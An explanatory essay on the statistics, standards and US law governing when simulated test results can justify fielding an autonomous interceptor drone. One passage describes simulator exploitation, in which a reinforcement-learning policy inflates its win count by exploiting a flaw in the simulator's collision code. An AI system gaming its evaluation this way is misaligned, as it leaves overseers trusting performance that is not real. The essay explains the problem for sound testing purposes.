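# When simulated wins can justify fielding an autonomous system

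## From a simulated win to a decision to field

Simulation-based testing means running a machine, or the software that controls it, inside a computer model of the world to estimate how it will perform in the real one. Engineers test cars, aircraft and medical devices this way, and armed forces test weapons. Autonomous systems, which choose their own actions without a person directing each one, often undergo extensive simulated testing. The rule such a system uses to choose its actions is called its policy. Engineers frequently produce the policy by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. This training takes so many trials that it usually happens in a simulator too. The system can therefore accumulate simulated wins (runs in which it meets its success criterion inside the simulator) long before anyone can test it fully in the real world, as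 software pilots did in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest of simulated air combat.

Someone must then judge whether those wins justify fielding the system (giving it to operational units for real use). There is considerable pressure to approve it early. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, a paper on American weapons testing, describes a military that can field software-based capabilities faster than testers can objectively assess them.

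The US Department of Defense has written rules on how simulation may inform decisions to field a system. The department has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, and newer issuances such as *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) use that name but cite older directives under the old one. Some of the rules may soon change, because the department planned as of March 2026 to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

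### 970 wins out of 1,000

A hypothetical interceptor drone guards a site by flying out to disable small attacking drones. It wins an engagement if the attacker never reaches the site. Its buyer requires it to win at least 90% of real engagements. So far it has won 970 of 1,000 simulated ones.

That is 97%, well above the threshold. The simulator draws wind gusts, sensor noise and starting positions at random, so another thousand runs would give a slightly different count. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of about 95.7% to 98.0%. Intervals calculated this way contain the long-run simulated rate at least 95% of the time, provided the runs are independent and the mix of scenarios stays the same.

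The interval around a simulated win rate covers only random variation inside the simulator. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), its manual on using simulation in operational tests, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects, and more samples reduce it. Systematic uncertainty comes from an unknown but constant error, and its size doesn't depend on the number of samples. The department's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) has a similar category, knowledge uncertainty, which shrinks only when testers collect data under new conditions. Its example is a foreign weapon whose performance is poorly known because intelligence is limited.

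The interceptor could easily run into that problem. Suppose the analysts who modelled the attacking drone put its top speed at 30 metres per second, and the real one reaches 45. All 1,000 runs then contain the same mistake. Ten thousand runs with the same win rate would narrow the interval to about 96.6% to 97.3%, but that would still be an estimate of the win rate against the slower drone.

Even if the drone's simulated win rate is 95.7%, the bottom of the original interval, its real win rate could be 5.7 percentage points lower and it would still pass. But the 1,000 runs put no limit on that difference, so evidence for a limit has to come from somewhere else.

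### What the inference assumes

Getting from "970 simulated wins" to "at least 90% of real engagements" takes four premises:

1. The simulator matches the world where it matters.
2. The wins do not depend on the simulator's errors.
3. The simulated opponents behave as real ones will.
4. The tested conditions cover the conditions of use.

No simulator matches the world in every respect, and it only needs to match where a difference would affect the result. For the interceptor, the colour of the grass is irrelevant, but the distance at which its camera can pick out a small drone against cloud matters a lot. If the simulated camera finds the attacker at 800 metres and the real one finds it at 500, then at a closing speed of 60 metres per second the real interceptor starts every chase five seconds late. The simulated 97% was then achieved by a better drone than the one the buyer is getting. A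 mismatch can also make the drone look worse than it is, for example if the simulator has too much wind. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance under matching conditions the sim-to-real gap.

A simulator can agree with live trials on almost every measure and still contain one error that produces false wins. Suppose its collision code counts any pass within two metres as a hit. A policy trained in that simulator may learn to fly past attackers without touching them, because training rewards those passes as hits. Success that depends on an error or omission in the simulator is called simulator exploitation, and unlike ordinary inaccuracy, it can only raise the score. If only 71 of the 970 wins were near misses of this kind that would fail in reality, the true count would be 899 and the drone would miss its requirement.

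A simulation that gets the physics right can still get the opponents wrong. The simulated attackers might all fly straight at the site because a programmer wrote them that way. Real operators will lose a few drones, work out why, and try coming in low, or in pairs, or from behind a building. If the simulated attackers don't adapt like this, the 97% could be accurate for the first week of use and useless by the second month. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether models of foreign forces are accurate. That should help with the speed and range of known equipment, but it is harder to see how any agency could confirm how an enemy will respond to a weapon it has not yet faced.

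Even if a simulator is faultless on all of these points, the inference can still fail if the runs left out conditions that occur in use. Suppose a fifth of real engagements take place in rain and the 1,000 runs were all dry. If the interceptor still wins 97% of real engagements in dry weather, it must win at least 62% of the wet ones to reach 90% overall (0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%). The simulated wins provide no evidence of whether it would. For this reason, the Department of Defense's manual requires the plan for checking a simulator to list the conditions that testers will vary and describe any they will hold fixed or leave out that could significantly influence the results.

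When a premise fails, the drone's real win rate may still be above 90%, but the simulated wins are no longer a reason to think so. The premises don't have to be perfectly true, but the buyer needs some assurance that all the shortfalls together lower the win rate by less than the 5.7-point margin.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Testers use three standard terms for the work of establishing trust in a simulator. According to *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Youngblood, Pace and colleagues, 2000), verification determines whether the developers built the simulation right, validation whether they built the right thing, and accreditation whether the simulation is appropriate for a particular use.

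Verification means checking that the simulator conforms to its designers' specification. Suppose the specification for the interceptor's simulator requires battery voltage to fall along a certain curve as the motors draw power. An engineer can verify that part without flying a drone, by running the code and comparing its output with the curve.

Validation is measuring how closely the simulator represents the real world for a stated use. Unlike verification, it requires real flights. Testers might send the interceptor against forty target drones, record how near it came to each, then simulate the same forty engagements and compare the distances. A simulator can pass verification and still fail validation. If the specification calls for steady wind, correct code will simulate steady wind, but gusts at the real site will still push the interceptor off course.

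Accreditation is an authority's official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a stated use. For the interceptor, a test agency might accredit the simulator for estimating the win rate against single small drones, in daylight, in winds below ten metres per second. That accreditation would not cover swarms or night. The Department of Defense's instruction includes the phrase "for a stated use" in its definitions of both validation and accreditation. The stated use, which testers call the intended use, specifies the exact question the results will answer, the conditions they will cover and the decision they will inform. Youngblood and colleagues describe accreditation as a management judgment, which seems right, because verification and validation produce evidence and someone with authority then decides that it is good enough.

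### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Military testers also classify simulations by whether the people and systems in them are real. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives the usual three categories. In a live simulation, real people operate real systems. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the systems are simulated.

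The interceptor's 1,000 runs were constructive simulations, meaning that software flew both sides. Testers could make a virtual version by having a human pilot fly the simulated attacker from a console. That would be slower and produce dozens of engagements instead of a thousand. But it would be a better check on how opponents behave, because a person who keeps losing will try things that no programmer scripted.

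Autonomous systems fit this scheme badly. HandWiki's *Live, Virtual, and Constructive* (2022), an online encyclopedia entry, notes that the scheme has no category for simulated people operating real equipment. An autonomous interceptor in flight nearly fits that description. The gap is less of a problem under the Department of Defense's instruction, which defines live testing as the testing of a physical system or its parts and does not mention who is at the controls. A flight by the real interceptor is therefore a live trial, even if its target exists only as a signal fed to its sensors.

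### Why testers simulate at all

Much can go wrong with simulation, but for most weapons nobody can run a thousand live tests instead. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible."

Scale is part of the obstacle. A thousand live engagements would use up many target drones, a good number of interceptors and months of range time. A raid by two hundred attackers at once may be more than any test range can stage. The Department of Defense's manual allows simulation for scenarios that testers cannot create live because of scale, safety or the limits of a test, and for extending a force when too few real units are available.

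Safety also limits live testing. The interceptor is meant to hit things in the air above places where people live or work. Testers can't rehearse that over an actual town, but they can do so in simulation without endangering anyone.

Testers seldom have the drones that an adversary will send, and may have only photographs, wreckage and estimates. They can fly a substitute that they believe is similar, or model the enemy drone in software. Both rely on the same incomplete intelligence, but a software model is much quicker to change when a better estimate arrives.

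Simulation also helps with secrecy, because runs on a computer in a closed building don't expose the interceptor's radio signals or tactics. At an open range, anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can record the signals, and anyone with a camera can film the tactics.

According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, engineers can also test a design virtually before a physical prototype exists, and can expose it to rare events and extreme weather that might not occur on a test range for years. These are good reasons to simulate, but if anything they are also reasons to doubt the results, because testers rely on simulation most where they have the least live data to check it against.

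### Accepting a simulator and approving a system

The decision to accept a simulator, called accreditation, is separate from the decision to approve the system, though people often treat them as one. In American practice, different people make the two decisions. Under the Department of Defense's manual, each service's operational test agency is the accreditation authority for operational tests. In these tests, which are independent of the developer, typical users operate a production-like system under realistic conditions. Acquisition officials decide whether to buy and field the weapon.

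Accrediting the simulator and approving the drone for fielding are separate decisions, and either can happen without the other. An agency might accredit the simulator, then find that the interceptor fails because it wins only 82% of its simulated runs. Or the agency might refuse accreditation because the simulated camera is too good, and officials might field the drone anyway on the strength of live trials. Even a 97% win rate in an accredited simulator doesn't establish that the drone is ready, because accreditation covers the use of the simulator for only one question. Approval depends on many others, including what the Department of Defense's instruction calls operational suitability: whether the system is reliable, whether crews can maintain it, and whether the supply and training exist to keep it working. Simulated wins don't show, for example, whether soldiers can keep the interceptor's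 batteries charged in winter.

American law also separates the decisions, at least for major programs. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the first limited batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count as that testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads DOT&E, must then report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) likewise concluded that simulation cannot replace operational testing, but recommended ways to use it in designing and evaluating those tests.

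The law restricts production, but it expressly anticipates that the department may put a weapon into operational use before the final production decision, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. A cheap interceptor might also be too small a program for these provisions to apply. Outsiders have less to go on now that DOT&E has pulled all its public reports from its website, as Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official could well face the interceptor's 970 wins with no statute forbidding its fielding and few published cases for comparison.

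## Deciding what the simulator has to show

The premises behind the interceptor's 970 wins are too broad to check as they stand. "The simulator matches the world where it matters" means little until someone says what the simulator is for. They should do this before testers start comparing the simulator with live flights. Otherwise, it is tempting to choose a purpose that fits whatever the simulator turns out to do well.

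### Why no simulator is valid in general

Some of the strongest doubts about validating models come from the earth sciences. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They called such a proof "verification", a word engineers use for the much weaker check that a model meets its specification. Mathematicians can prove theorems because they work in a closed system, defined entirely by its axioms, whereas groundwater is an open system. Geologists measure the rock at a few boreholes and estimate everything in between, and even the measurements rest on assumptions.

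A model can be false and still predict what the geologists observed, so inferring its truth from the match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Two errors in a model can cancel out, especially after modellers have adjusted its parameters to fit past data. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that agreement with observation only partially confirms a model, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

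The interceptor's simulator could easily contain two errors that cancel. Suppose again that the simulated camera sees 300 metres too far, which gives the drone an extra five seconds at a closing speed of 60 metres per second. Suppose also that the simulated motors are too weak, which adds about five seconds to every chase. If testers test only at that closing speed, the simulator will match reality almost perfectly. Against slower attackers, at a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the camera error gives the drone ten extra seconds and the motor error still takes away only about five, so the simulated drone has about five seconds more than the real one.

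The philosopher Wendy Parker, in *Model Evaluation* (2020), defends the more modest standard that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose. A model can contain known falsehoods and still be adequate if they don't spoil the answer its users need. Adequacy also depends on who will use the model, how, and in what circumstances. A flawless simulator that takes a week to run one engagement is inadequate if the fielding decision is due in less than a week. By this standard, the simulator with two errors may be adequate for estimating the win rate at closing speeds near 60 metres per second but not at 30.

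The two positions are compatible. "This simulator is adequate for estimating the daylight win rate to within three points" is a claim about future flights, so no number of past flights can prove it. But testers can try to refute it by flying in conditions picked from the stated range and seeing whether the error stays within the limit, which they can't do for "this simulator is true". The interceptor is also easier to study than an aquifer, because its makers know what they put into it and can fly it again. Weather is harder to study and the enemy is harder still, so the argument of Oreskes and colleagues still mostly applies to them.

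Official guidance is close to Parker's view. NASA (2026) says in its simulation handbook that models are never exact representations, and that what a model leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. The Department of Defense warns in its manual that a simulation may be "valid under some conditions and not others".

### Three uses and the evidence they need

Choosing between designs usually takes the least evidence. Suppose the interceptor could either ram attackers or fire a net at them, and in simulation the ramming version wins 97% of engagements and the net version wins 89%. The engineers only need the ranking to be right. If the simulated camera sees too far, it inflates both win rates, but the ranking may still be right.

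An error in the simulator can make the ranking wrong if it favours one design. Gusts blow a net off course more than they deflect a heavy drone, so a simulator with too little wind overstates the net's performance relative to the drone's. In this example the error is harmless, because the net loses even with the advantage. If the net had won, the result would have been very weak evidence that it was the better design. Engineers therefore need evidence about the errors that affect the two designs differently, and can worry less about the rest. They will also have a chance to catch mistakes later, because the chosen design still has to go through live trials.

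Testers need more evidence to extend live results to conditions they cannot create. Suppose they have flown the interceptor forty times in winds up to 8 metres per second and want to know how it flies at 12. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to collect live data in a way that keeps such extrapolation to a minimum, but it allows them to extrapolate from physical law or other well-established knowledge if they understand the simulator's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. Wind is a good candidate because the force on the airframe grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, making it about 2.25 times as large at 12 metres per second as at 8, and engineers can check the airframe in a wind tunnel and the motors on a bench. The manual calls this part-by-part approach structural validation, which also includes checking the connections between the parts.

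Extrapolating from live flights to a raid by twenty attackers is much harder to justify. Several interceptors might chase the same target or jam each other's radio links, and no flight against a single attacker would reveal either problem, so the live data provide no basis for extrapolation. According to the manual, missing live data may prevent accreditation under such conditions.

A simulation generally needs the most evidence behind it when it replaces live trials that testers could have flown. The simulated win rate itself has to be accurate across the whole range of conditions, and no later flight will catch a mistake. Testers also need many live trials to show that a simulator can stand in for live trials, so replacement makes most sense for repeat work. If the simulator has matched 200 flights of the current interceptor, it might replace most of the flights for a version with a lighter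 battery. It would be a weaker substitute after a change to the policy, since a new policy may fly in ways that trigger simulator errors that the old one did not.

The order is only a rule of thumb. Extending results to a swarm may well need more evidence than replacing the two-hundredth daylight flight.

### Writing the intended use

Here is a bad statement of intended use for the interceptor's simulator:

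> The simulator will support assessment of the interceptor's effectiveness in realistic conditions.

Almost any simulator would satisfy it. It names no decision, no measure of effectiveness, no conditions that anyone could reproduce and no limit on error. A better one might read:

> The test agency will use the simulator and 40 live trials to estimate how often the interceptor stops a single small drone from reaching the site. The estimate will inform the decision on whether to field 50 interceptors. It applies to daylight, dry weather, winds below 10 metres per second, and attackers flying at 15 to 45 metres per second on any of twelve listed routes. The simulated win rate may exceed the real one by at most three percentage points. When simulated engagements are matched to live trials, the average distance at which the camera finds the attacker must agree to within 10%, and the average closest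 approach to within half a metre. Nobody may use the results for night, rain, groups of attackers, or attackers that change their tactics in response to the interceptor.

The statement limits only optimism in the simulated win rate because an optimistic simulator might put a bad drone in charge of a site, which is worse than delaying a good one, as a pessimistic simulator might. A buyer under attack every night might want a limit on pessimism too. The statement includes distances because they can show a mismatch between simulated and real engagements much sooner than wins and losses can. Estimating a real win rate near 95% to within three points takes about 200 live engagements.

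The buyer also needs a basis for choosing the three points. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, a study of simulated blood flow, proposes judging a model's error against the gap between its prediction and the threshold that matters. In that study, the threshold is the stress that damages red blood cells. A larger error is acceptable when the prediction is far from the threshold.

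The corresponding gap for the interceptor is its 5.7-point margin. Adopting 5.7 points as the limit would be a mistake, because it would leave no allowance for other shortfalls, such as opponents who adapt, and would derive the limit from the result it is supposed to judge. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the test agency writes the accreditation plan at the start, and that plan must set the acceptable uncertainty. If the buyer had set a three-point limit in advance, the lower end of the simulated interval would have needed to reach 93%, which takes 946 wins in 1,000 runs. The interceptor's 970 wins would exceed that by 24.

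NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires a record of the intended use, including the decisions the results will inform, and a separate record of the acceptance criteria. Combining the two records, as the interceptor's statement does, makes it harder to quote the purpose without the limits.

What people use a simulator for can also change over time. NASA's handbook distinguishes the intended use from the permissible use, which developers determine after verification and validation, and from the proposed use, which is what a later user wants to do. The interceptor's simulator might have an intended use that covers winds up to 10 metres per second, but a permissible use that stops at 7 because the weather stayed calm during the live trials. A year later, the commander of a coastal site proposes to rely on it for winds of 9. Under the handbook, somebody must then either cut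 back the proposed use or proceed at risk. This at least forces a decision, whereas otherwise people would probably keep relying on the old accreditation without checking whether it covered the new use.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

Three percentage points might be too strict for a drone that guards a car park and too loose for one that guards a hospital. Medical-device engineers have a standard for this kind of judgement, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40, 2018). It covers physics-based models of medical devices, and the 2018 edition is still current. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) also recommends a risk-informed framework.

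The process described in *In silico trials* starts with a question of interest about the device. Engineers then define the context of use, which is the model's role in answering that question. From this they work out the model risk, which determines the credibility goals that verification and validation must meet. Model risk has two components. Model influence is how heavily the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the outcome could be if the answer is wrong. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the standard guides engineers on how rigorous to be but gives no step-by-step procedure for verification or validation.

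*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies the standard to two contexts of use for bone plates. In one, engineers check the model against bench tests of an existing plate, then use it as the only evidence about a modified design. In the other, they also bench-test the new plates, and the regulatory decision is based mainly on those tests. Model influence is much higher in the first case. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) describes a more cautious use, in which engineers use a model to identify the worst-case size of a knee-implant part for fatigue testing.

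*Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* points out that model influence depends on the context of use, but decision consequence does not. For the interceptor, the question of interest is whether it wins at least 90% of real engagements under the stated conditions. If the answer is wrong, an attacker gets through, whether that answer came from a simulator or a test range. The buyer can reduce the simulator's influence by flying more live trials, but can reduce the consequence only by changing the decision, perhaps by fielding five interceptors at a site that already has guns.

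The ASME standard is for physics-based models, so it can help with the interceptor's camera and motors, but it is not meant for models of what an enemy will decide to do.

NASA's standard puts the same two components in a matrix, which programs may adjust. A simulation in the red area is a clear candidate for meeting every requirement of the standard. If it falls in the yellow area, the program's managers and a technical authority decide whether it should. If it falls in the green area, there is no critical reason to apply the standard.

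| Influence of the simulation | I: Negligible consequence | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

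NASA counts death or permanent disability as catastrophic, so an interceptor that guards people belongs in the right-hand column. If the 1,000 runs are the only evidence, their influence is controlling and the result is red. Ample test data from a similar interceptor would bring the influence down to 4, which is still red. Some flights of the real interceptor in its real environment would bring it down to 2, which is yellow, and no number of further flights would make the result green.

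The standard then grades the simulation on separate factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. The 2024 revision split these into five factors for the simulator's capability, such as verification and validation, and six for a particular set of results, such as the quality of the inputs and the treatment of uncertainty. The validation grades show how the demands grow:

- Level 1 requires a sound conceptual model for a clearly stated problem.
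- Level 2 requires favourable comparison with a representative system, for at least some of the important outputs. Another company's quadcopter might do.
- Level 3 requires favourable comparison with the real system in a representative environment, for all the important outputs and over a significant part of its operating range.
- Level 4 requires favourable comparison with the real system in its operating environment, for every output and over the whole range.

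For levels 2 to 4, comparison with a more detailed simulation also counts, if that simulation has itself reached that level. There is no partial credit, and NASA advises against combining the grades, because the factors are largely independent. A simulator with four 4s and a 1 for validation would have a good-sounding average of 3.4 even though nobody had compared it with a real flight. Each program sets its own threshold for each factor. A simulator on its first use gets at most 1 for how well the proposed use matches earlier ones, however good its physics.

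Scaling evidence to risk in this way is sensible, but the buyers who most need a credible simulator are the least able to show that they have one. A simulation has controlling influence when there are no data from the real system in its real environment, no data from a similar system and no other model. That leaves almost nothing to compare the simulation with, so it is hard to see how its validation could score above 1.

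### The limit in American law

Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars major weapons programs from going beyond low-rate initial production on the basis of simulation alone. It also excludes assessments based exclusively on program documents, such as design specifications. Section 139, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions", plus the evaluation of its results.

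Congress amended section 139 in 2025 to require the Director to align operational testing with the objectives of the defence acquisition system, guarantee the Director access to the services' approved test plans, and allow contracts with federally funded research centres. It did not change the definition of a field test. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, had the same wording on 12 November 2026, and its latest listed amendment dates from 2021.

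The exclusion is narrow because it covers only assessments based "exclusively" on simulation, and the law sets no minimum number of live flights. An assessment that combined a thousand simulated engagements with one live flight would fall outside it. Other provisions make it difficult to rely on so little live testing. The Director must approve the adequacy of the test plans in writing before operational testing of a major program begins, and the contractor's employees generally may not take part in the initial operational test.

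Since 2018 the Director has also had a right to prompt access to data on any simulation that the services propose to use in operational testing, including evidence from its verification, validation and accreditation. In a passage reproduced on the contracting website Wifcon, the legislators who negotiated that year's defence act said they were concerned that programs were using models "in lieu of real world testing" without having verified, validated or accredited them.

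The Department of Defense's manual and instruction apply to every acquisition pathway, so they cover even an interceptor too cheap to fall under the bar on production. The instruction calls for dedicated operational tests with simulation results "as appropriate". But the department can rewrite these policies without Congress. The one remaining statutory route is section 139, which lets the Director designate a program as major. Section 4171 then requires written approval of the test plans and a report to Congress before the final production decision. Whether the law requires anyone to fly the interceptor could therefore depend on whether the Director considers the program important enough to designate.

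## Comparing the simulator with live trials

The interceptor's buyer needs live trials to judge the simulator, even if no law requires them. The statement of intended use limits how far the simulated win rate, detection distance and closest approach may differ from the real ones, and testers can only measure those differences by flying the interceptor.

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends a procedure from the *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis* (Wojton, Avery and colleagues, 2019), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that supports the Pentagon's test office. Testers first state the intended use. They then choose what to measure and which conditions to vary, set acceptable differences between simulated and real results, and estimate how much data they need. Next, they alternate between running the simulator, testing the real system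 and improving the simulator. When the simulator seems good enough, they verify the final version, compare it with real data and decide whether it is acceptable.

### What to measure

Testers have to compare simulated and live win rates because the buyer cares about the win rate. But live flights are scarce, and testers can detect a mismatch in fewer of them by comparing miss distances. The generic missile program in an IDA (2015) briefing therefore reports the probability of a kill but validates its simulator on miss distance.

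Suppose the distance at which the interceptor's real camera detects an attacker varies between flights with a standard deviation of 100 metres. Forty flights then give the average to within about 32 metres. The intended-use statement allows a 10% difference, which is 80 metres if the simulated average is 800, so forty flights are enough to check it. But the same flights could easily leave the win rate uncertain by 12 points either way, four times its three-point limit.

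A simulator can also match the live win rate but misrepresent how the interceptor wins. Suppose the interceptor wins 95% of engagements both in simulation and in live trials. In simulation it typically reaches the attacker 400 metres from the site, but in live trials it does so only 60 metres away. An attacker slightly faster than the test targets would beat the real interceptor, but the simulator would still show a win. Testers would notice the difference if they also compared the time from detection to launch, the length of the chase and where it ended.

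Averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose the two drones touch if their centres pass within 0.6 metres. In simulation, every pass is at about 0.5 metres. In reality, nine passes in ten are at 0.2 metres and the tenth is at 3 metres, for an average of 0.48 metres. The averages are almost the same, but the real drone misses one attacker in ten while the simulated drone misses none. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which the guidebook describes, compares whole distributions by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Here 90% of real passes come within 0.3 metres and no simulated ones do, so the gap is 90 percentage points. The test needs more data than a comparison of averages, and it handles only one set of conditions at a time.

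### Which conditions to test

The interceptor is intended for winds up to 10 metres per second, attacker speeds of 15 to 45 metres per second, and twelve routes. Forty live trials can't cover every combination. Simulated runs cost much less, so testers can do more of them and cover these conditions more densely.

The Department of Defense's manual requires programs to use experimental design techniques, including space-filling designs, which scatter runs across the whole range of conditions. A common space-filling design is the Latin hypercube. For ten runs, testers divide the ranges of wind speed and attacker speed into ten bands each, then choose ten combinations that use each band exactly once. A careless choice could pair the lightest wind with the slowest attacker, and so on up to the strongest wind and the fastest attacker, which would make it impossible to separate the effects of wind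 and attacker speed. Testers therefore use software to find an arrangement that keeps the runs far apart.

The guidebook's rule of thumb is ten runs per continuous factor, multiplied by the number of combinations of any categorical factors. The interceptor has two continuous factors and 12 combinations, which gives 10 × 2 × 12, or 240 conditions. This is only a starting point. Because gusts and sensor noise are random in this simulator, testers would also repeat each condition several times.

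*Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* (Miller, 2023) uses a simulated paper aeroplane to illustrate the benefit of scattering runs across the range of possible settings. The distance the aeroplane flies depends on its launch speed, its launch angle and how it was folded, and a plot of that distance has ridges and several peaks. Tests at a few fixed settings would miss them, but 300 scattered runs are more likely to find them. The interceptor might have a similar problem with attackers that fly past a particular building at 33 metres per second. Testers who simulated only the slowest and fastest attackers would miss it.

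Analysts can fit a simpler statistical model, called a metamodel, to the simulator's results and use it to predict results for conditions the simulator hasn't run. Miller recommends metamodels for spotting implausible behaviour and for choosing which conditions to fly. If the metamodel predicts a sharp drop in the win rate near 33 metres per second, some of the forty live trials should be flown near that speed. But a metamodel can't validate the simulator, because it is fitted only to the simulator's own results.

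Live trials need a design that uses fewer runs. The guidebook describes a test of a system that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles, with five factors such as range and altitude. About 34 runs give an 80% chance of detecting each factor's effect, and each interaction between two factors, provided the effects are at least twice the size of the random variation. Testers should also randomise the order of flights. If they flew all the slow attackers on a calm morning and all the fast ones on a gusty afternoon, they couldn't tell whether speed or wind had caused the losses.

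### Running matched trials

For each live trial, testers recreate its conditions in the simulator. They can choose the attacker's route and speed in advance, but they have to record the wind on the day and enter it afterwards. Under the manual, live data must be directly comparable to the runs for record, the simulator runs that count in the official evaluation. Live flights with last year's policy would not be comparable to runs for record with this year's.

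A live trial happens once, but testers can simulate it many times. IDA (2015) describes how the test community had struggled to compare a few live results with the many simulated ones from a Navy test bed for ship defence, which can repeat an event tens or even hundreds of times.

One approach is to rank each live result among its simulated repeats. If the real interceptor's closest approach is worse than 90 of 100 simulated ones, that alone means little, because it would happen one time in ten even if the simulator were perfect. Fisher's combined probability test combines the results of several independent flights. If three flights each have a probability of 0.1, the test statistic is −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms, or about 13.8. With a perfect simulator, a value that high would occur only about 3% of the time, so the three flights together are fairly good evidence that the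 simulator is optimistic.

### Why finding no difference is not validation

Suppose the interceptor's win rate is 97% in simulation and 80% in reality, and testers fly ten live trials. They apply a standard significance test, in which they assume that the simulator is right. They reject that assumption only if a result at least as bad as the live one would then have a probability below 5%.

If the drone's real win rate matched the simulator's 97%, it would lose at least one of ten trials about 26% of the time, so one loss is not enough to reject the simulator. It would lose two or more about 3% of the time, so testers reject the simulator at two losses. But a drone with a real win rate of 80% would lose at most one of ten trials about 38% of the time (0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.38), and testers would then find "no significant difference" even though the simulator was wrong by 17 percentage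 points.

Calculating this chance before the trials is the purpose of power analysis. Power is the probability that a test will detect an error of a given size, here 62%. The manual gives power analysis as an example of how programs should work out in advance how much data is enough. For the interceptor, the results are:

| Live trials | Losses needed to reject 97% | Chance of missing the error if the real rate is 80% | Chance of missing the error if the real rate is 90% |
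|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 3 | 21% | 68% |
| 40 | 4 | 3% | 42% |
| 100 | 7 | Under 0.1% | 12% |

Forty trials will probably expose a very bad simulator, but they could easily miss an error of seven points, more than twice what the buyer allows.

A worked example in the guidebook has even less data. The simulated system succeeds in 8 of 22 runs and the real one in 1 of 4. Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples, gives a p-value of 1, so the evidence does not indicate that the simulator is invalid. This is correct, but it provides almost no information about the simulator, because with those 22 simulated runs, only four successes in the four live runs would have led to rejection at the 5% level.

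This kind of test rewards programs for collecting less data, because a program can improve its simulator's chance of passing by flying fewer trials. With a single live trial, the test would miss the interceptor's 17-point error 80% of the time.

Some programs have not run a formal test. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016), J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's test director, complained that models had been accredited after someone looked at live and simulated data and judged them "close enough". In *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models* (2022), Su, McCarty and colleagues still found rigorous statistical validation challenging to implement, although policy increasingly emphasised it. The 2024 manual replaced Gilmore's memo but kept much of its approach.

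### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Testers start by assuming that the simulator's error is larger than a set margin, and reject that assumption only if the data rule it out. A small sample therefore makes the simulator less likely to pass. ASTM, a standards organisation, requires the margin to be set before the test and notes that experts usually choose it by consensus.

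The interceptor's simulated win rate is 97%, and it may exceed the real rate by at most three points, so testers must show that the real rate is at least 94%. Ten wins in ten trials would not be enough, because an interceptor with a real win rate of 75% would achieve that about 6% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, testers need at least 49 trials without a loss. Even if the simulator were perfect, the interceptor would have only a 22% chance of winning all 49. With 300 trials, testers could accept up to 11 losses, and a perfect simulator would pass about 81% of the time.

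So the buyer's 40 trials can't establish the three-point limit. Winning 39 of them would show only that the simulated rate exceeds the real one by no more than about eight points. The buyer could pay for more flights, accept a looser limit, or keep the limit as a goal and rely mainly on the distances, where equivalence is much easier to show. If the real camera finds attackers at an average of 780 metres, give or take 32, the whole interval lies within 80 metres of the simulated 800, and the camera model passes.

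Equivalence tests also help when there is too much data for an ordinary significance test. With thousands of simulated runs and hundreds of flights, a 15-metre difference in detection distance might be statistically significant, but according to the guidebook, such a difference may have no practical importance. The simulator would pass an equivalence test because 15 metres is well within the 80-metre margin.

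### Thirty-four wins in forty trials

Suppose the interceptor wins 34 of its 40 matched trials, or 85%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 70% to 94%. If the real win rate were the simulated 97%, the interceptor would lose six or more of 40 trials only about 0.1% of the time, so testers can reject the simulated rate.

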